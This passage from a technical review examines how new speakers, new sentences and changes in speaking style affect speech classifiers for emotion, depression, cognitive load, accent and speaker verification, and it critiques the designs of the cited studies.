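| Four different emotions, never the one to be recognised | 72.6% |
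| Four different emotions, possibly including the one to be recognised | 73.8% |

Neutral examples from the same speaker improved accuracy by 3.5 points, and varied emotional examples improved it by up to 7.4. Even examples that excluded the correct emotion improved it by 6.2 points, so the model was not just matching the test recording to a similar example. How a person sounds when sad apparently helps to interpret the same person's anger. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes a system that animates faces from speech, reports a similar pattern but gives no figures. One neutral recording of a new user improved emotion recognition noticeably, and fine-tuning on a few labelled recordings per emotion improved it more.

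This loss is real, not a product of the test design. A classifier that has never heard a person lacks information that would help it, and a random split supplies that information when a new user would not. The 9-point gain estimates only what the model can recover from a few examples, not the whole effect of personal expression. A model trained on hundreds of recordings of the same person might gain more.

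### An experiment that would separate the causes

The depression study's design, with a fixed test set and training sets of equal size, would also work for emotion. It would need a corpus in which many speakers each perform several sentences twice in every emotion. Researchers would train a series of models, each time adding more recordings of the test speakers and removing the same number of recordings of other people.

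| Material from the test speakers in training | What a gain over the previous row would measure |
|---|---|
| None | Starting point |
| Neutral recordings without labels, used only to re-centre the features | Knowledge of the person's ordinary voice |
| Every emotion, but only on other sentences | Knowledge of the person's way of expressing emotion |
| Also the other take of each test recording | Memory of near-identical performances |
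| Also altered copies of the test recordings | Leakage through augmentation |

The neutral recordings must be unlabeled, or the model could learn that these voices are always neutral. Repeating the first row with 2, 8, 20 and several hundred training speakers, while keeping the number of recordings fixed, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from having too few voices. If accuracy on new speakers rises steeply with the number of voices, the earlier models were trained on too little of the natural variety in voices.

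A variant of Chaibub Neto's shuffling could add an upper limit on memorisation. Their version applies only where each person has one label, but they suggest restricted shuffling for other tasks. For emotion, a researcher could swap the labels within each speaker, so that one actor's anger is always labelled "sad" and another's "happy", in both training and test data. No general rule about anger could then predict the labels, so any accuracy above chance on familiar speakers would have to come from memorising how each speaker sounds.

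Testing whether a depression classifier relies on speaker identity requires recordings of the same people at several visits, including some whose diagnosis changed between visits. Researchers would train the classifier on the earlier visits and test it on the later ones. If it recognises voices, it would repeat the old diagnosis for people who had recovered or become ill, whereas if it detects depression, it would predict the new one. Using different visits would also separate the effect of the voice from that of the room and microphone in a single interview.

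## What happens with unseen sentences

Tests of emotion classifiers often use new speakers but rarely new sentences. Atmaja and Sasou tested both on JTES, a Japanese corpus in which 50 men and 50 women each read 200 sentences. New sentences lowered accuracy about ten times as much as new speakers did. That ratio depends heavily on how the corpus pairs sentences with emotions and on some very small test sets.

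### Four splits of one corpus

The sentences in JTES come from Twitter. Its designers collected 500 posts for each of four emotions (joy, anger, sadness and neutral), using emotion-related words to label them. They then kept the 50 posts per emotion that gave the best spread of sounds. With 100 speakers, these 200 sentences make 20,000 recordings.

Atmaja and Sasou described each recording with 6,552 statistics, such as averages and ranges of pitch, loudness and the energy in different frequency bands, and trained a small neural network on them. They built four test sets of 400 recordings. In one set of experiments, they trained on all the data each split allowed, which was 14,400 recordings when speakers and sentences were both new and 19,600 otherwise. In another, they limited every training set to 14,400 recordings.

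| What is new in the test | Accuracy, all allowed training data | Accuracy, equal training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Speakers | 88.9% | 86.6% |
| Sentences | 65.0% | 62.4% |
| Speakers and sentences | 70.7% | 70.7% |

With equal training sets, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on new speakers and 27 points on new sentences. Oddly, it was 8.3 points higher when both were new than when only the sentences were (last row). The interaction defined earlier is −11 points. A floor effect does not explain this, because guessing would give 25% accuracy. The conditions ranked in the same order when Atmaja and Sasou averaged 30 training runs, so the ranking is not due to random variation in training.

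They suggest that the model may learn more under the split where both are new, and propose examining it with t-SNE. A simpler explanation is that the two tests contain different sentences, and one has very few. Each sentence occurs in 100 recordings, one per speaker. The test with only new sentences has 400 recordings, and in the larger experiments all other recordings are in the training set, so the test must contain exactly four sentences, presumably one per emotion. By the same arithmetic, the test with only new speakers has two speakers. The test where both are new is broader. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), Atmaja and Sasou describe the same split, which trains on 90 speakers reading 160 sentences and tests on the other 10 speakers reading the other 40.

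With only four test sentences, each one determines a quarter of the score. A classifier that got 83% of the recordings right for three of them and none for the fourth would have an accuracy of 62%. The reported standard errors, all below one point, do not include this variation between sentences, because Atmaja and Sasou kept each test set fixed and varied only the training. If accuracy differed between sentences with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 10 points for four sentences and about 3 for 40, so a gap of 8.3 points could easily be due to chance. The model tested on four sentences could also train on 196 others, compared with 160 for the model tested on 40, so its task should have been easier.

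The large drop on new sentences is much better supported than the order of the last two rows. Even on 40 sentences and new speakers, accuracy was 16 points below the score for new speakers alone. In a follow-up, *Effects of Data Augmentations on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), Atmaja and Sasou used vectors from a wav2vec 2.0 model already fine-tuned on emotional speech. They held out 4,000 recordings at a time, from either 20 speakers or 40 sentences. Recall (UAR) was 97.1% on new speakers and 75.1% on new sentences. The better features raised both scores but left a gap of 22 points.

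The four conditions can share one test set if the training set changes instead, although Atmaja and Sasou write that they cannot. Suppose the test set is always the 400 recordings of 10 speakers reading 40 sentences. Training on all other recordings makes both the speakers and the sentences familiar. Leaving out the 10 speakers' other recordings makes the speakers new, and leaving out everyone's readings of the 40 sentences makes the sentences new. Leaving out both makes both new and gives the 14,400 training recordings of the original experiment. All four training sets could be cut to that size, and the shared test set would remove differences in the difficulty of the test recordings.

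### When the sentence gives away the emotion

Even with a shared test set, a classifier could label JTES recordings correctly by recognising the sentence, because no sentence occurs in two emotions. *JVNV* (2023), which introduces another Japanese emotional corpus, describes JTES as having 50 scripts for each emotion. In the test where only the speakers are new, the training data can contain up to 98 other people reading the same sentence with the same label. Recognising the sentence should not be hard, since averages of the energy in each frequency band reflect the overall mix of sounds.

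The drop on new sentences therefore has two possible causes. Let $a$ be the accuracy that the classifier reaches from delivery alone, and $r$ the share of recordings whose sentence it recognises. On familiar sentences its accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{familiar}} = r + (1-r)\,a .$$

If $a$ is 70.7% on all sentences, the classifier would only need to recognise 64% of the familiar ones to reach 89.4%, and the whole drop on new sentences would come from losing that shortcut. At the other extreme, $r$ is 0, and the classifier identifies delivery less accurately on new sentences because their different sounds change the measurements. Any mixture of these two explanations also fits the results.

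Atmaja and Sasou cite a study in which people identified the intended emotion in JTES from the sound with 75.5% accuracy. Their own network scored well above this on familiar sentences and below it on new ones. Memorising the sentences is a natural explanation for its lead on familiar ones, since listeners who don't know the sentence list can't use that shortcut, but a network trained on thousands of recordings from one corpus could have other advantages.

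Wording can also help a classifier on new sentences. The follow-up cites one that scored 66.3% on JTES using only the words. Such a classifier could reach 100% on sentences from its training data, so the test sentences were probably new, and their meaning still predicted the emotion far better than chance. A network that takes acoustic statistics as input can hardly pick up the meaning of a tweet, but a fine-tuned encoder may, as the experiments with neutral synthetic speech showed for podcasts.

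Chaibub Neto and colleagues' shuffling test would separate the two causes if researchers shuffled the labels among sentences instead of people. Any accuracy above 25% on familiar sentences would then come from the classifier recognising those sentences.

The other solution is a corpus in which actors perform every sentence in every emotion, such as EMO-DB, which has ten sentences. One can train a classifier on eight of those sentences and test it on the other two. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* therefore overstates the problem when it calls a text-independent test on EMO-DB structurally impossible because all actors speak the same sentences. The paper also reports that, across all speakers, sad recordings have longer pauses and angry ones sound staccato. It treats these patterns as cues tied to the text, but they may be how people sound when sad or angry. If the classifier learns where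 the pauses fall in a particular sentence, it is using a shortcut that only a test on other sentences can reveal. Baah-Mensah and Owusu held out only speakers in their audit, so it does not show whether this happens.

### Labels that depend partly on the wording

In most corpora the link between wording and label is looser than in JTES, and harder to notice. For example, Busso and Narayanan's *Scripted dialogs versus improvisation* reports that 55% of IEMOCAP comes from three ten-minute plays, which each pair of actors performed, and the rest from improvised scenes such as losing one's baggage. The scripted part has a vocabulary of 1,489 words, against 2,864 in the improvised part. Among recordings on which the raters agreed, 23% of the scripted ones were angry, compared with 7% of the improvised ones. Holding out a pair of actors keeps their voices out of training, but the training data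 still contains the same scripted lines spoken by other pairs.

Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, measured how repeated lines affect scores on IEMOCAP. They trained one classifier on transcripts and one on hand-designed acoustic features, and divided the corpus at random, by speaker, or by both speaker and script. The transcript classifier scored much higher under the first two divisions than under the third. The best size for the transcript network also changed when the script was new. With both speaker and script held out, average recall was 55.2% from the transcripts, 56.0% from the acoustic features and about 65% from the two combined. Earlier studies had found transcripts clearly superior to sound on this corpus, which Pepino's team attributes to the repeated lines.

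The acoustic classifier, however, did about as well on a new script as on a familiar one. It had access to the repeated lines too but apparently couldn't use them. So overlap in wording inflates a score only if the model can recognize the wording. Pepino's acoustic network was small and had no pretraining, and a large encoder might behave more like the transcript classifier.

In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in a corpus for recognising cognitive load, a speaker's mental effort. Participants read sentences aloud and judged whether they made sense while memorising letters, under low, medium or high load. The corpus has no transcripts, so the team transcribed its 1,800 recordings automatically, grouped them by wording and found only 81 different sentences.

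The team then predicted the load without using the sound. They gave every test recording of a sentence the load label that sentence had most often in the training data. This method achieved a recall of 57% on the test set, compared with 33% for guessing. It would have done no better than guessing if the designers had drawn the sentences independently for each participant, so particular sentences must have tended to recur at the same load.

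The team then re-split the corpus so that no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets. The lookup fell to 33% because it has no entries for new sentences. The informative results come from two systems that use sound, one rebuilt from the winner of a 2014 competition and one based on HuBERT.

| System | Familiar sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by sentence | 57% | 33% |
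| 2014 competition system | 64% | 51% |
| HuBERT | 74% | 52% |

HuBERT was ten points ahead of the older system on familiar sentences but only one point ahead on new ones, so its lead on this benchmark seems to have come mostly from the wording. Both systems stayed well above chance on new sentences, so they had also learned something about load. Unlike the first split, the second had the same speakers in training and test, which could have made the task easier. The drops of 13 and 22 points may therefore even understate the effect of new wording.

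Pešán's team also tested a lookup on IEMOCAP that gave each recording the most common emotion of its play or improvised scene. The lookup reached a recall of 62%, and a classifier on transcripts reached 61%. Published systems that use the sound scored between 67% and 71%, so the lookup came within ten points of the best of them while ignoring the recording itself. This does not prove that the speech models rely on the scene, because actors in a sad scene mostly do sound sad, and a model that responds only to delivery would often agree with the lookup.

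In natural conversation, as with the podcasts discussed earlier, a link between wording and emotion is not necessarily a flaw. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) compared sound and words on MELD, a collection of conversations with several speakers and seven emotion labels. One pipeline fed vectors from a large speech encoder into a small classifier. The other transcribed the speech automatically and fed vectors from a language model into the same kind of classifier. The text pipeline scored slightly higher, with a weighted F1 of 51.5% against 49.3%, and manual transcripts raised its score to 60.9%. In the cognitive-load corpus, by contrast, the experimenters chose the sentences, so a sentence that happened to recur at high load doesn't help predict the load on the next person who reads it.

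### An early attempt to separate voice, wording and emotion

Before self-supervised encoders, Mariooryad and Busso tried in *Compensating for Speaker or Lexical Variabilities in Speech for Emotion Recognition* (2014) to measure how much speakers, phones and emotions each contribute to the acoustic features, and to remove the unwanted parts. They used 3,695 IEMOCAP recordings and 57 features, such as pitch, loudness and the energy in frequency bands. For every occurrence of a phone, they stretched or compressed the course of each feature into a vector of ten values, one per time point.

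Their measure asks how much the spread of these vectors shrinks once a factor is known. Let $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_A$ be the covariance matrix of feature $A$ over all phones, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{A\mid f}$ the covariance matrix for one value $f$ of a factor $F$, such as a single speaker. The trace of the matrix, written tr, adds up the variances. The measure is

$$\mathrm{RM}(A;F) = \mathrm{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_A)-\sum_{f}P(f)\,\mathrm{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{A\mid f}) .$$

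Suppose the total variance is 10, and the average variance is 4 within one phone, 9 within one speaker and 9.5 within one emotion. Holding the phone, speaker or emotion fixed then reduces the variance by 6, 1 or 0.5, respectively. Mariooryad and Busso rescale such reductions to add up to 100%, which gives 80% for phones, 13% for speakers and 7% for emotions.

On the real data, the averages were 76% for phones, 15% for speakers and 9% for emotions. Because of the rescaling, these percentages leave out all variation that none of the three factors explains. They also differ greatly between features:

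| Feature | Phones | Speakers | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 2% | 77% | 21% |
| Loudness (signal energy) | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| Average of all 57 features | 76% | 15% | 9% |

A classifier that relied on pitch would therefore lose more accuracy with new speakers than with new phones. The 76% also overstates the effect of a new sentence on a whole recording, because averaging over an utterance weakens the effect of the phones more than that of the voice. However, the analysis covers one phone at a time, so it misses the melody of a question or the stress on a particular word, which also depend on the sentence. Mariooryad and Busso note that longer units could have given different percentages.

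To remove the effect of the phones, they convert each phone $i$ to the statistics of a reference phone, the "a" in "about". If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean vector of a phone, and $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{D}$ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, the corrected vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{V}_{\mathrm{ref}}\mathbf{D}_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}\mathbf{D}_i^{-1/2}\mathbf{V}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_i)+\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\mathrm{ref}} .$$

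The formula subtracts the phone's average, evens out its spread in every direction, and then applies the reference's spread and average. Mariooryad and Busso estimate these statistics only from neutral recordings. All neutral phones then look alike, while emotional speech still differs from them. The speaker correction works the same way, with one woman's voice as the reference.

Correcting for phones raised the emotion share from 9% to 41%, while correcting for speakers raised it only to 12%. Recognition improved far less. The test used linear classifiers on one new speaker at a time, with either all 57 features or the roughly 36 that the analysis had linked to emotion.

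| Features | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, phones corrected | Accuracy, speakers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| All | 55.3% | 56.8% | 54.5% |

The best gain is 2.2 points (4.1% relative), and it requires a transcript aligned with the audio. Mariooryad and Busso do not consider the speaker correction a significant improvement, and it slightly reduced accuracy when all features were used. The corpus was too small to apply both corrections together. The test speakers performed the same plays as the training speakers, so the experiment did not measure whether the phone correction helps on new sentences. It might help more there, since evening out the phones may also have removed a shortcut that was useful on familiar lines, which would hide part of the benefit.

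### Tasks in which new wording costs little

Unseen sentences should do less harm when the wording carries little information about the label. Some evidence comes from models that predict how listeners would rate synthetic speech from 1 to 5. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, adapted six such predictors to a Chinese and a Japanese listening test and compared their errors on familiar and new texts. Only two of the 12 comparisons showed a significantly larger error on new texts. Both were for wav2vec 2.0 models on the Japanese data, and Cooper's team suspects that these encoders had learned something about the text because their developers built them for speech recognition. However, all six predictors did significantly worse on new synthesisers, both on the Chinese data and on a third, English set.

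We would expect this if voice quality has little to do with the text being read. But the Chinese test set had only two new texts and the Japanese test set had five, and comparisons that small can easily miss a real effect.

More recently, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) tested phone recognition separately on new speakers and new texts in *Structured Phonological Representations for Audio–Articulatory rtMRI Speech Classification*. They used recordings of 12 people speaking inside an MRI scanner, which films the tongue, lips and throat. One model received only the outlines of these organs, and others also received vectors from a speech encoder. The test on new texts used the same speakers but new passages and conversation topics. For the test on new speakers, the team trained on eight people, used two for development and tested on the other two.

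| Input | Macro-F1, new texts | Macro-F1, new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines only | 24.4% | 19.3% |
| Outlines and HuBERT | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Outlines and WavLM | 64.0% | 67.0% |

The model with outlines alone did worse on new speakers than on new texts, even when it only had to recognise broader properties such as voicing or vowel height. That makes sense, because the outlines depend directly on a person's anatomy. With sound from HuBERT or WavLM, new texts were slightly harder than new speakers. These encoders were pretrained on a great many voices, while the small network on top was trained on only a few passages. The differences are only a few points, though, and with just two test speakers they could have been reversed by chance. The study also has no test with both a familiar speaker and a familiar text, so it doesn't show how much either new condition lowers performance.

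### Comparing new sentences with new speakers

New sentences tend to lower scores more than new speakers do when a classifier can infer the label from a sentence it saw in training. This table compares the studies, and the last column gives scores for familiar speakers reading new text.

| Study and task | What a familiar sentence reveals | New speakers, familiar text | Familiar speakers, new text |
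|---|---|---|---|
| Atmaja and Sasou, emotion | The label | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Pešán and colleagues, cognitive load with HuBERT | Part of the label | 74% | 52% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, transcribing impaired speech | The whole transcript | 2.6% error | 5.0% error |
| Hernandez and colleagues, phones with WavLM | Little about a single sound | 67% | 64% |

The speech recogniser outputs the sentence itself, so if it was trained on a sentence, it can guess the whole from a few recognisable sounds. This probably matters most for people whose speech is hard to understand. Among the new speakers whose speech another recogniser transcribed least accurately, fine-tuning removed about 71% of the errors when most of the sentences had appeared in training, but only 41% when all were new. Across all new speakers, the error rate was 2.58% on seen sentences and 6.42% on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues treat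 this difference as an association, not a causal effect. Arora and colleagues' results on spoken commands fit the same pattern. The phrasing of a command determines the intended action, and new phrasings hurt performance far more than new speakers did.

New speakers lower accuracy more than new sentences do when the speaker's identity reveals the label. In the depression interviews, each person has one label, and accuracy fell by 39 points when the speakers were new. A classifier still scored 97.65% on new stretches of talk from familiar speakers. These results largely reflect which property each corpus ties to the label, so they don't show that depression classifiers handle new wording well and new voices badly, or that emotion classifiers do the opposite.

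For the same reason, JTES can't show whether voices or sentences are harder for emotion recognition in general. A fair comparison needs a corpus with similar variety in speakers and sentences, where neither predicts the label. A classifier trained on 90 speakers and 5 sentences will probably do worse on a new sentence than on a new speaker, and the reverse is likely with 5 speakers and 90 sentences. The result also depends on how many speakers and sentences are held out, as the four sentences in JTES show.

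How much the unseen sentences differ from the training sentences also matters. The two RAVDESS sentences, for example, differ in only two phones, so training on one and testing on the other is a much easier test than most new wording outside the corpus.

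## Changes in prosody and speaking style

People can say the same words in very different ways. *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode*, a 1996 workshop paper by Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues, describes a test by the research institute SRI. The same speakers produced the same word sequences over the telephone in real conversation, while acting the conversation out, and while reading it aloud. A speech recogniser had an error rate of 52.6% on the conversations, 37.4% on the acted versions and 28.8% on the read ones. Today's recognisers make far fewer errors, but the design still isolates delivery, because neither the speaker nor the words change.

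Prosodic shift is a difference between training and test data in how people deliver the same words, so that $q(u \mid s,c)$ differs from $p(u \mid s,c)$, where $u$ is the prosody of a recording. Going from reading to conversation changes a little more than prosody, since people also weaken or drop phones and can lose the whole first syllable of "because". Laan and van Bergem (1993), in *The contribution of pitch contour, phoneme durations and spectral features*, separated these effects by swapping the pitch, durations and energy of identically worded read and spontaneous utterances before playing them to listeners. The same swaps would show which part of a style change makes a classifier fail.

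The shift also differs from person to person. Batliner, Kompe and colleagues (1995), in *Can You Tell Apart Spontaneous and Read Speech*, recorded four people solving problems in pairs, and had them read their own utterances aloud nine months later. Spontaneous speech was faster on average and had a narrower pitch range, but not every speaker followed this pattern. Using prosody alone, a simple classifier told the two styles apart with 74% to 79% accuracy when fitted to one speaker, and with only 65% when fitted to all four. (These figures are slightly optimistic, because the team tested on the training utterances.)

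The cues also vary between collections. In *Classification of Spontaneous and Scripted Speech for Multilingual Audio*, Elisha, McDowell and colleagues (2024) trained a style detector on podcasts with a standard set of hand-designed acoustic features. Its AUC was 0.87 on other podcasts, but it did no better than guessing on a French corpus (0.53) and a mostly non-podcast English one (0.46).

### Why the usual splits miss this change

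If a person reads a sentence in the training data and says it in conversation in the test data, the four-cell design treats this as a familiar speaker with a familiar sentence, so its baseline includes a prosodic shift. Ordinary corpora rarely contain such pairs. If everyone in a corpus reads aloud, speaker-independent and text-independent splits, even combined, test the classifier only on read speech, not conversation.

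New speakers and sentences do bring some new prosody with them. Even if each person would deliver each sentence exactly as before, the overall mix of deliveries in the test data is

$$q(u)=\sum_{s,c}p(u\mid s,c)\,q(s,c),$$

which changes whenever the speakers or sentences do. The RAVDESS measurements showed that pitch and loudness depend on both, and Ostendorf and colleagues note that even how carefully people articulate depends on the words. Speakers often shorten "going to" to "gonna" before a verb but not before a noun phrase, and they tend to slur information that the listener already has. Part of a drop on new speakers or sentences may therefore come from prosody, and a good score on them does not show that a classifier can handle a new style.

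To test for that, researchers have to hold out style separately, as a third property. The deepfake benchmark ShiftySpeech does this with its emotive and spontaneous test domains. Ideally, researchers would train a classifier on read speech, then compare its results on a second reading and a spontaneous version of the same words by the same speakers.

### Regional accent in read and spontaneous speech

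In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on a speaking style absent from their training data. They used the German corpus RVG1, which has read speech from 500 people in nine dialect regions and spontaneous speech from 498 of them. They turned each person's speech in each style into one vector and trained small classifiers to predict the region. They always tested on new speakers, so any extra drop in performance between styles cannot come from the speakers being new.

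They compared ten representations:

- the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser
- three self-supervised encoders (WavLM, HuBERT and a multilingual wav2vec 2.0)
- the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio
- two speaker embeddings, x-vector and ECAPA, from networks trained to tell people apart
- two sets of hand-designed features, one phonological and one acoustic
- the internal vectors of Mimi, a network for compressing audio

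Whisper was the best of the ten models when training and test speech had the same style, with an unweighted average recall of 48.9% on read speech and 43.1% on spontaneous speech. When trained on read speech and tested on spontaneous speech, it fell to 11%, which is chance level for nine regions. When trained on spontaneous speech and tested on read speech, it reached 18%. The multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model fell from 39.1% on read speech to 14% and 19% when the styles differed. ECAPA scored much lower with matched styles but hardly changed when they differed, falling from about 25% to 23%.

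The team also predicted the coordinates of people's home towns. Whisper's median error rose from 148 km to 363 km between styles, compared with 242 km for always guessing the average location. Such a large error suggests that the change of style shifted the vectors systematically, rather than only blurring the regional differences. Subtracting each style's average vector would be a simple way to check this.

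Several controls help explain why recall falls when moving from read to spontaneous speech. Many speakers read the same prompts, but with no sentence shared between training and test, Whisper's recall on read speech fell only from about 48% to 40%, about a fifth of its loss when moving to spontaneous speech. Giving both styles the same amount of speech changed almost nothing. Predicting the region from age and sex alone gave a recall of only 14%. Microphones mattered more, with recall averaging 36% when training and test used the same one and 27% when they did not.

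The study still does not isolate the effect of prosody, because vocabulary and formality changed along with the delivery. The read part consists mainly of digits, numbers, commands and phonetically balanced sentences. In the spontaneous part, people imagined addressing someone from their home region, which may well have brought out more dialect.

### Does it help to discard the speaker?

To find out why some representations held up better, Perez-Toro and colleagues compared each person's spontaneous vector with the read vectors of all 498 people. The most similar read vector came from the same person about 99% of the time with the speaker embeddings and 72% with Mimi, but at most 10% with Whisper, the self-supervised encoders and Qwen2-Audio. Across the ten representations, this matching accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.74 with accent recall between styles.

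The correlation is fragile. It stays between 0.64 and 0.81 when any single representation is left out, but is no longer statistically significant when the two speaker embeddings are both left out. Even the smallest p-value among the four correlations tested, 0.014, is above the corrected threshold of 0.0125. Ten representations, some closely related, are too few to establish a general rule.

Discarding speaker information may not always make a classifier more robust. ECAPA is trained to keep what distinguishes a speaker across recordings and ignore what varies. A person's regional accent is fairly constant, so ECAPA keeps some accent information when the speaking style changes. Emotion varies within a person, so the same training would tend to remove it. A speaker embedding may therefore be a sensible starting point for classifying accent but a poor one for classifying emotion.

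In the depression experiments, frozen wav2vec 2.0 vectors were enough to identify speakers within a single interview. An encoder with this much speaker information can still fail to match people across styles, if a change of style moves its vectors further than a change of speaker does. A representation that changes little with style seems to help with accent, and removing speaker information from an encoder would not necessarily produce one.

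### Recognising a voice in another style

Speaker verification measures more directly how much a change of style disturbs a representation of the voice. *Do you read me?* (Martinek, Gajewska and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2025) compares four systems on 100 Polish speakers, each of whom read twelve one-minute texts and spoke freely for twelve minutes. SKA-TDNN and MFA-Conformer are also designed to reject synthetic speech. The table gives equal error rates for deciding whether speech comes from the same person or a different one.

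| System | Both spontaneous | Both read | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Resemblyzer | 0.46% | 0.32% | 11.57% |
| SKA-TDNN | 1.52% | 1.01% | 23.28% |
| MFA-Conformer | 4.19% | 3.39% | 32.92% |

Different wording probably does not explain the large errors between styles, because the read texts ranged from fiction to science and errors within read speech were still low. But the size of the effect depends on the system. SpeechBrain's ECAPA system was almost unaffected, which is consistent with ECAPA's near-perfect matching on the German data. On a second corpus, with 26 English speakers, the errors between styles were 0.24%, 2.62%, 2.88% and 18.75%, in the order of the table. The language or the recordings, as well as the style, may therefore have contributed to SKA-TDNN's very high error on the Polish recordings.

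More exaggerated prosody causes more errors. *Variable frame rate-based data augmentation to handle speaking-style variability* (Afshan, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports that an older system had an error of 0.57% when both recordings were conversations, 3.03% when one was a conversation and the other was read speech, and 22.12% when the second recording was of people talking to pets. The last figure is imprecise because the test included only 16 recordings of pet-directed speech.

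Emotion can have a similar effect. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) averages results from twelve speech encoders on RAVDESS, where the actors and sentences stay the same across emotions. The average error was 8.3% for two neutral recordings, 25.6% for a neutral and a fearful one, and 19.1% for two fearful ones. Most of the increase appears even when both recordings are fearful, so fearful speech is harder in itself, and the mismatch adds about 6.5 points. The researchers could not verify that the recording pairs were comparable across conditions, so these figures are rough.

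### When tone and words conflict

An emotion classifier can fail on a new delivery because it misclassifies the tone or because it relies on the words instead. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built TWIN-SER, a benchmark of clips whose words suggest one emotion and whose tone conveys another. A language model wrote the lines and situations in which someone would say them with a different emotion, such as an employee gloomily saying "I love it. Another spreadsheet." A speech synthesiser produced the lines in 21 voices, and twelve people discarded clips whose tone was unclear, leaving 378 clips (230 in Chinese and 148 in English). The correct label for each clip is the emotion in its tone.

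For most systems, the team froze an encoder and trained a small classifier on its averaged vectors, using six emotion corpora. They prompted the two Qwen models directly. Their own system, DAS, combines Whisper's vectors with those of a speech-generation network. The table compares accuracy on three test sets: ESD, one of the training corpora; Emo-Emilia, a new corpus without deliberate conflict; and TWIN-SER.

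| System | ESD | Emo-Emilia | TWIN-SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 80.1% | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| WavLM | 77.4% | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Whisper | 84.5% | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| emotion2vec | 51.4% | 52.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 37.0% | 69.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.6% | 70.6% | 34.7% |
| DAS | 87.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |

Peng and colleagues attribute HuBERT's fall from 80.1% to 32.9% to the conflict. But HuBERT does almost as badly on Emo-Emilia, and so do WavLM and Whisper relative to their ESD scores, so the change of corpus probably explains most of the fall for all three. The evidence for a conflict effect is much stronger for emotion2vec, an encoder pretrained on emotional speech, and the Qwen models, because all of them score 21 to 37 points lower on TWIN-SER than on Emo-Emilia. DAS does best under conflict, but its result is somewhat optimistic because the team chose some of its settings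 by their TWIN-SER scores.

Fear and disgust were the hardest emotions. The team broke down errors by emotion for six systems, and none of the six classified any of the 61 fear and disgust clips correctly. The scarcity of both emotions in the training data is a more likely reason than the small number of test clips, which the team partly blames but which cannot affect what a model learned in training. ESD, which supplied over a third of the training hours, contains neither emotion.

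A conflict test, in which tone and words point to different emotions, separates reliance on wording from sensitivity to prosody better than a held-out sentence does. The answer indicates whether the classifier followed the tone or the words. On a held-out sentence, a classifier can answer correctly from the meaning alone, and a wrong answer may only mean that a shortcut it learned in training no longer works, as in JTES.

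This works best if researchers score each answer against both emotions. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues did so in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025), a year before TWIN-SER. They synthesised 104 sentences, each in four tones (angry, happy, neutral and sad), and told four audio-language models to ignore the words. A model that follows only the words would therefore match the tone in exactly a quarter of cases. The results below are for sentences that name an emotion, with ranges over three synthesisers.

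| Classifier | Answer matches the tone | Answer matches the words |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the tone (in theory) | 100% | 25% |
| Follows only the words (in theory) | 25% | 100% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25–29% | 94–100% |
| SALMONN | 27–29% | 80–90% |
| Classifier trained on acoustic emotion | 48–53% | 27–31% |

Audio Flamingo 3 almost always classified the clips by their words, despite the instruction. The words mostly did not affect the acoustic classifier's output. Its tone score of about 50% is respectable, given that human listeners recognised the intended tone in only 39% to 62% of the clips, depending on the synthesiser.

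Synthetic conflicts between words and tone are more extreme than those in most real speech, but milder ones matter too. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how far the emotion in the words lay from the emotion in the sound in acted, conversational and spontaneous recordings. A larger mismatch raised the odds of error for the main model tested on each corpus when that model received the audio. On the acted corpus, classifiers trained on the same emotion measurements showed no such increase in errors and, if anything, did better on mismatched recordings. The measure of emotion in the sound came from a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on podcasts, and a similar model's valence estimates depended partly on the words. The true mismatch between tone and words may therefore be larger than measured.

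## Deepfake detectors and harmful-speech filters

The person who makes a deepfake chooses the voice, the words and the speech synthesiser, so all three are often new to the detector in the same recording. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, mention a British energy company that transferred $243,000 in 2019 after a synthetic voice imitated the chief executive of its parent company. That script could not have been in any detector's training data, and the voice and synthesiser might well have been missing too.

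The three also affect one another. Sun and colleagues note that text-to-speech systems can pronounce common words consistently but slip into irregular accents on rare ones. Voice-conversion systems, which make one person's speech sound like another's, copy the timbre and average prosody but do not reliably copy the accent. The traces of synthesis that a detector looks for therefore depend partly on the words and the voice. Most tests avoid this difficulty. *XMAD-Bench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, points out that researchers generally test detectors on fakes made with the same tools as the training fakes, whereas in real use neither the speaker nor the tool is known.

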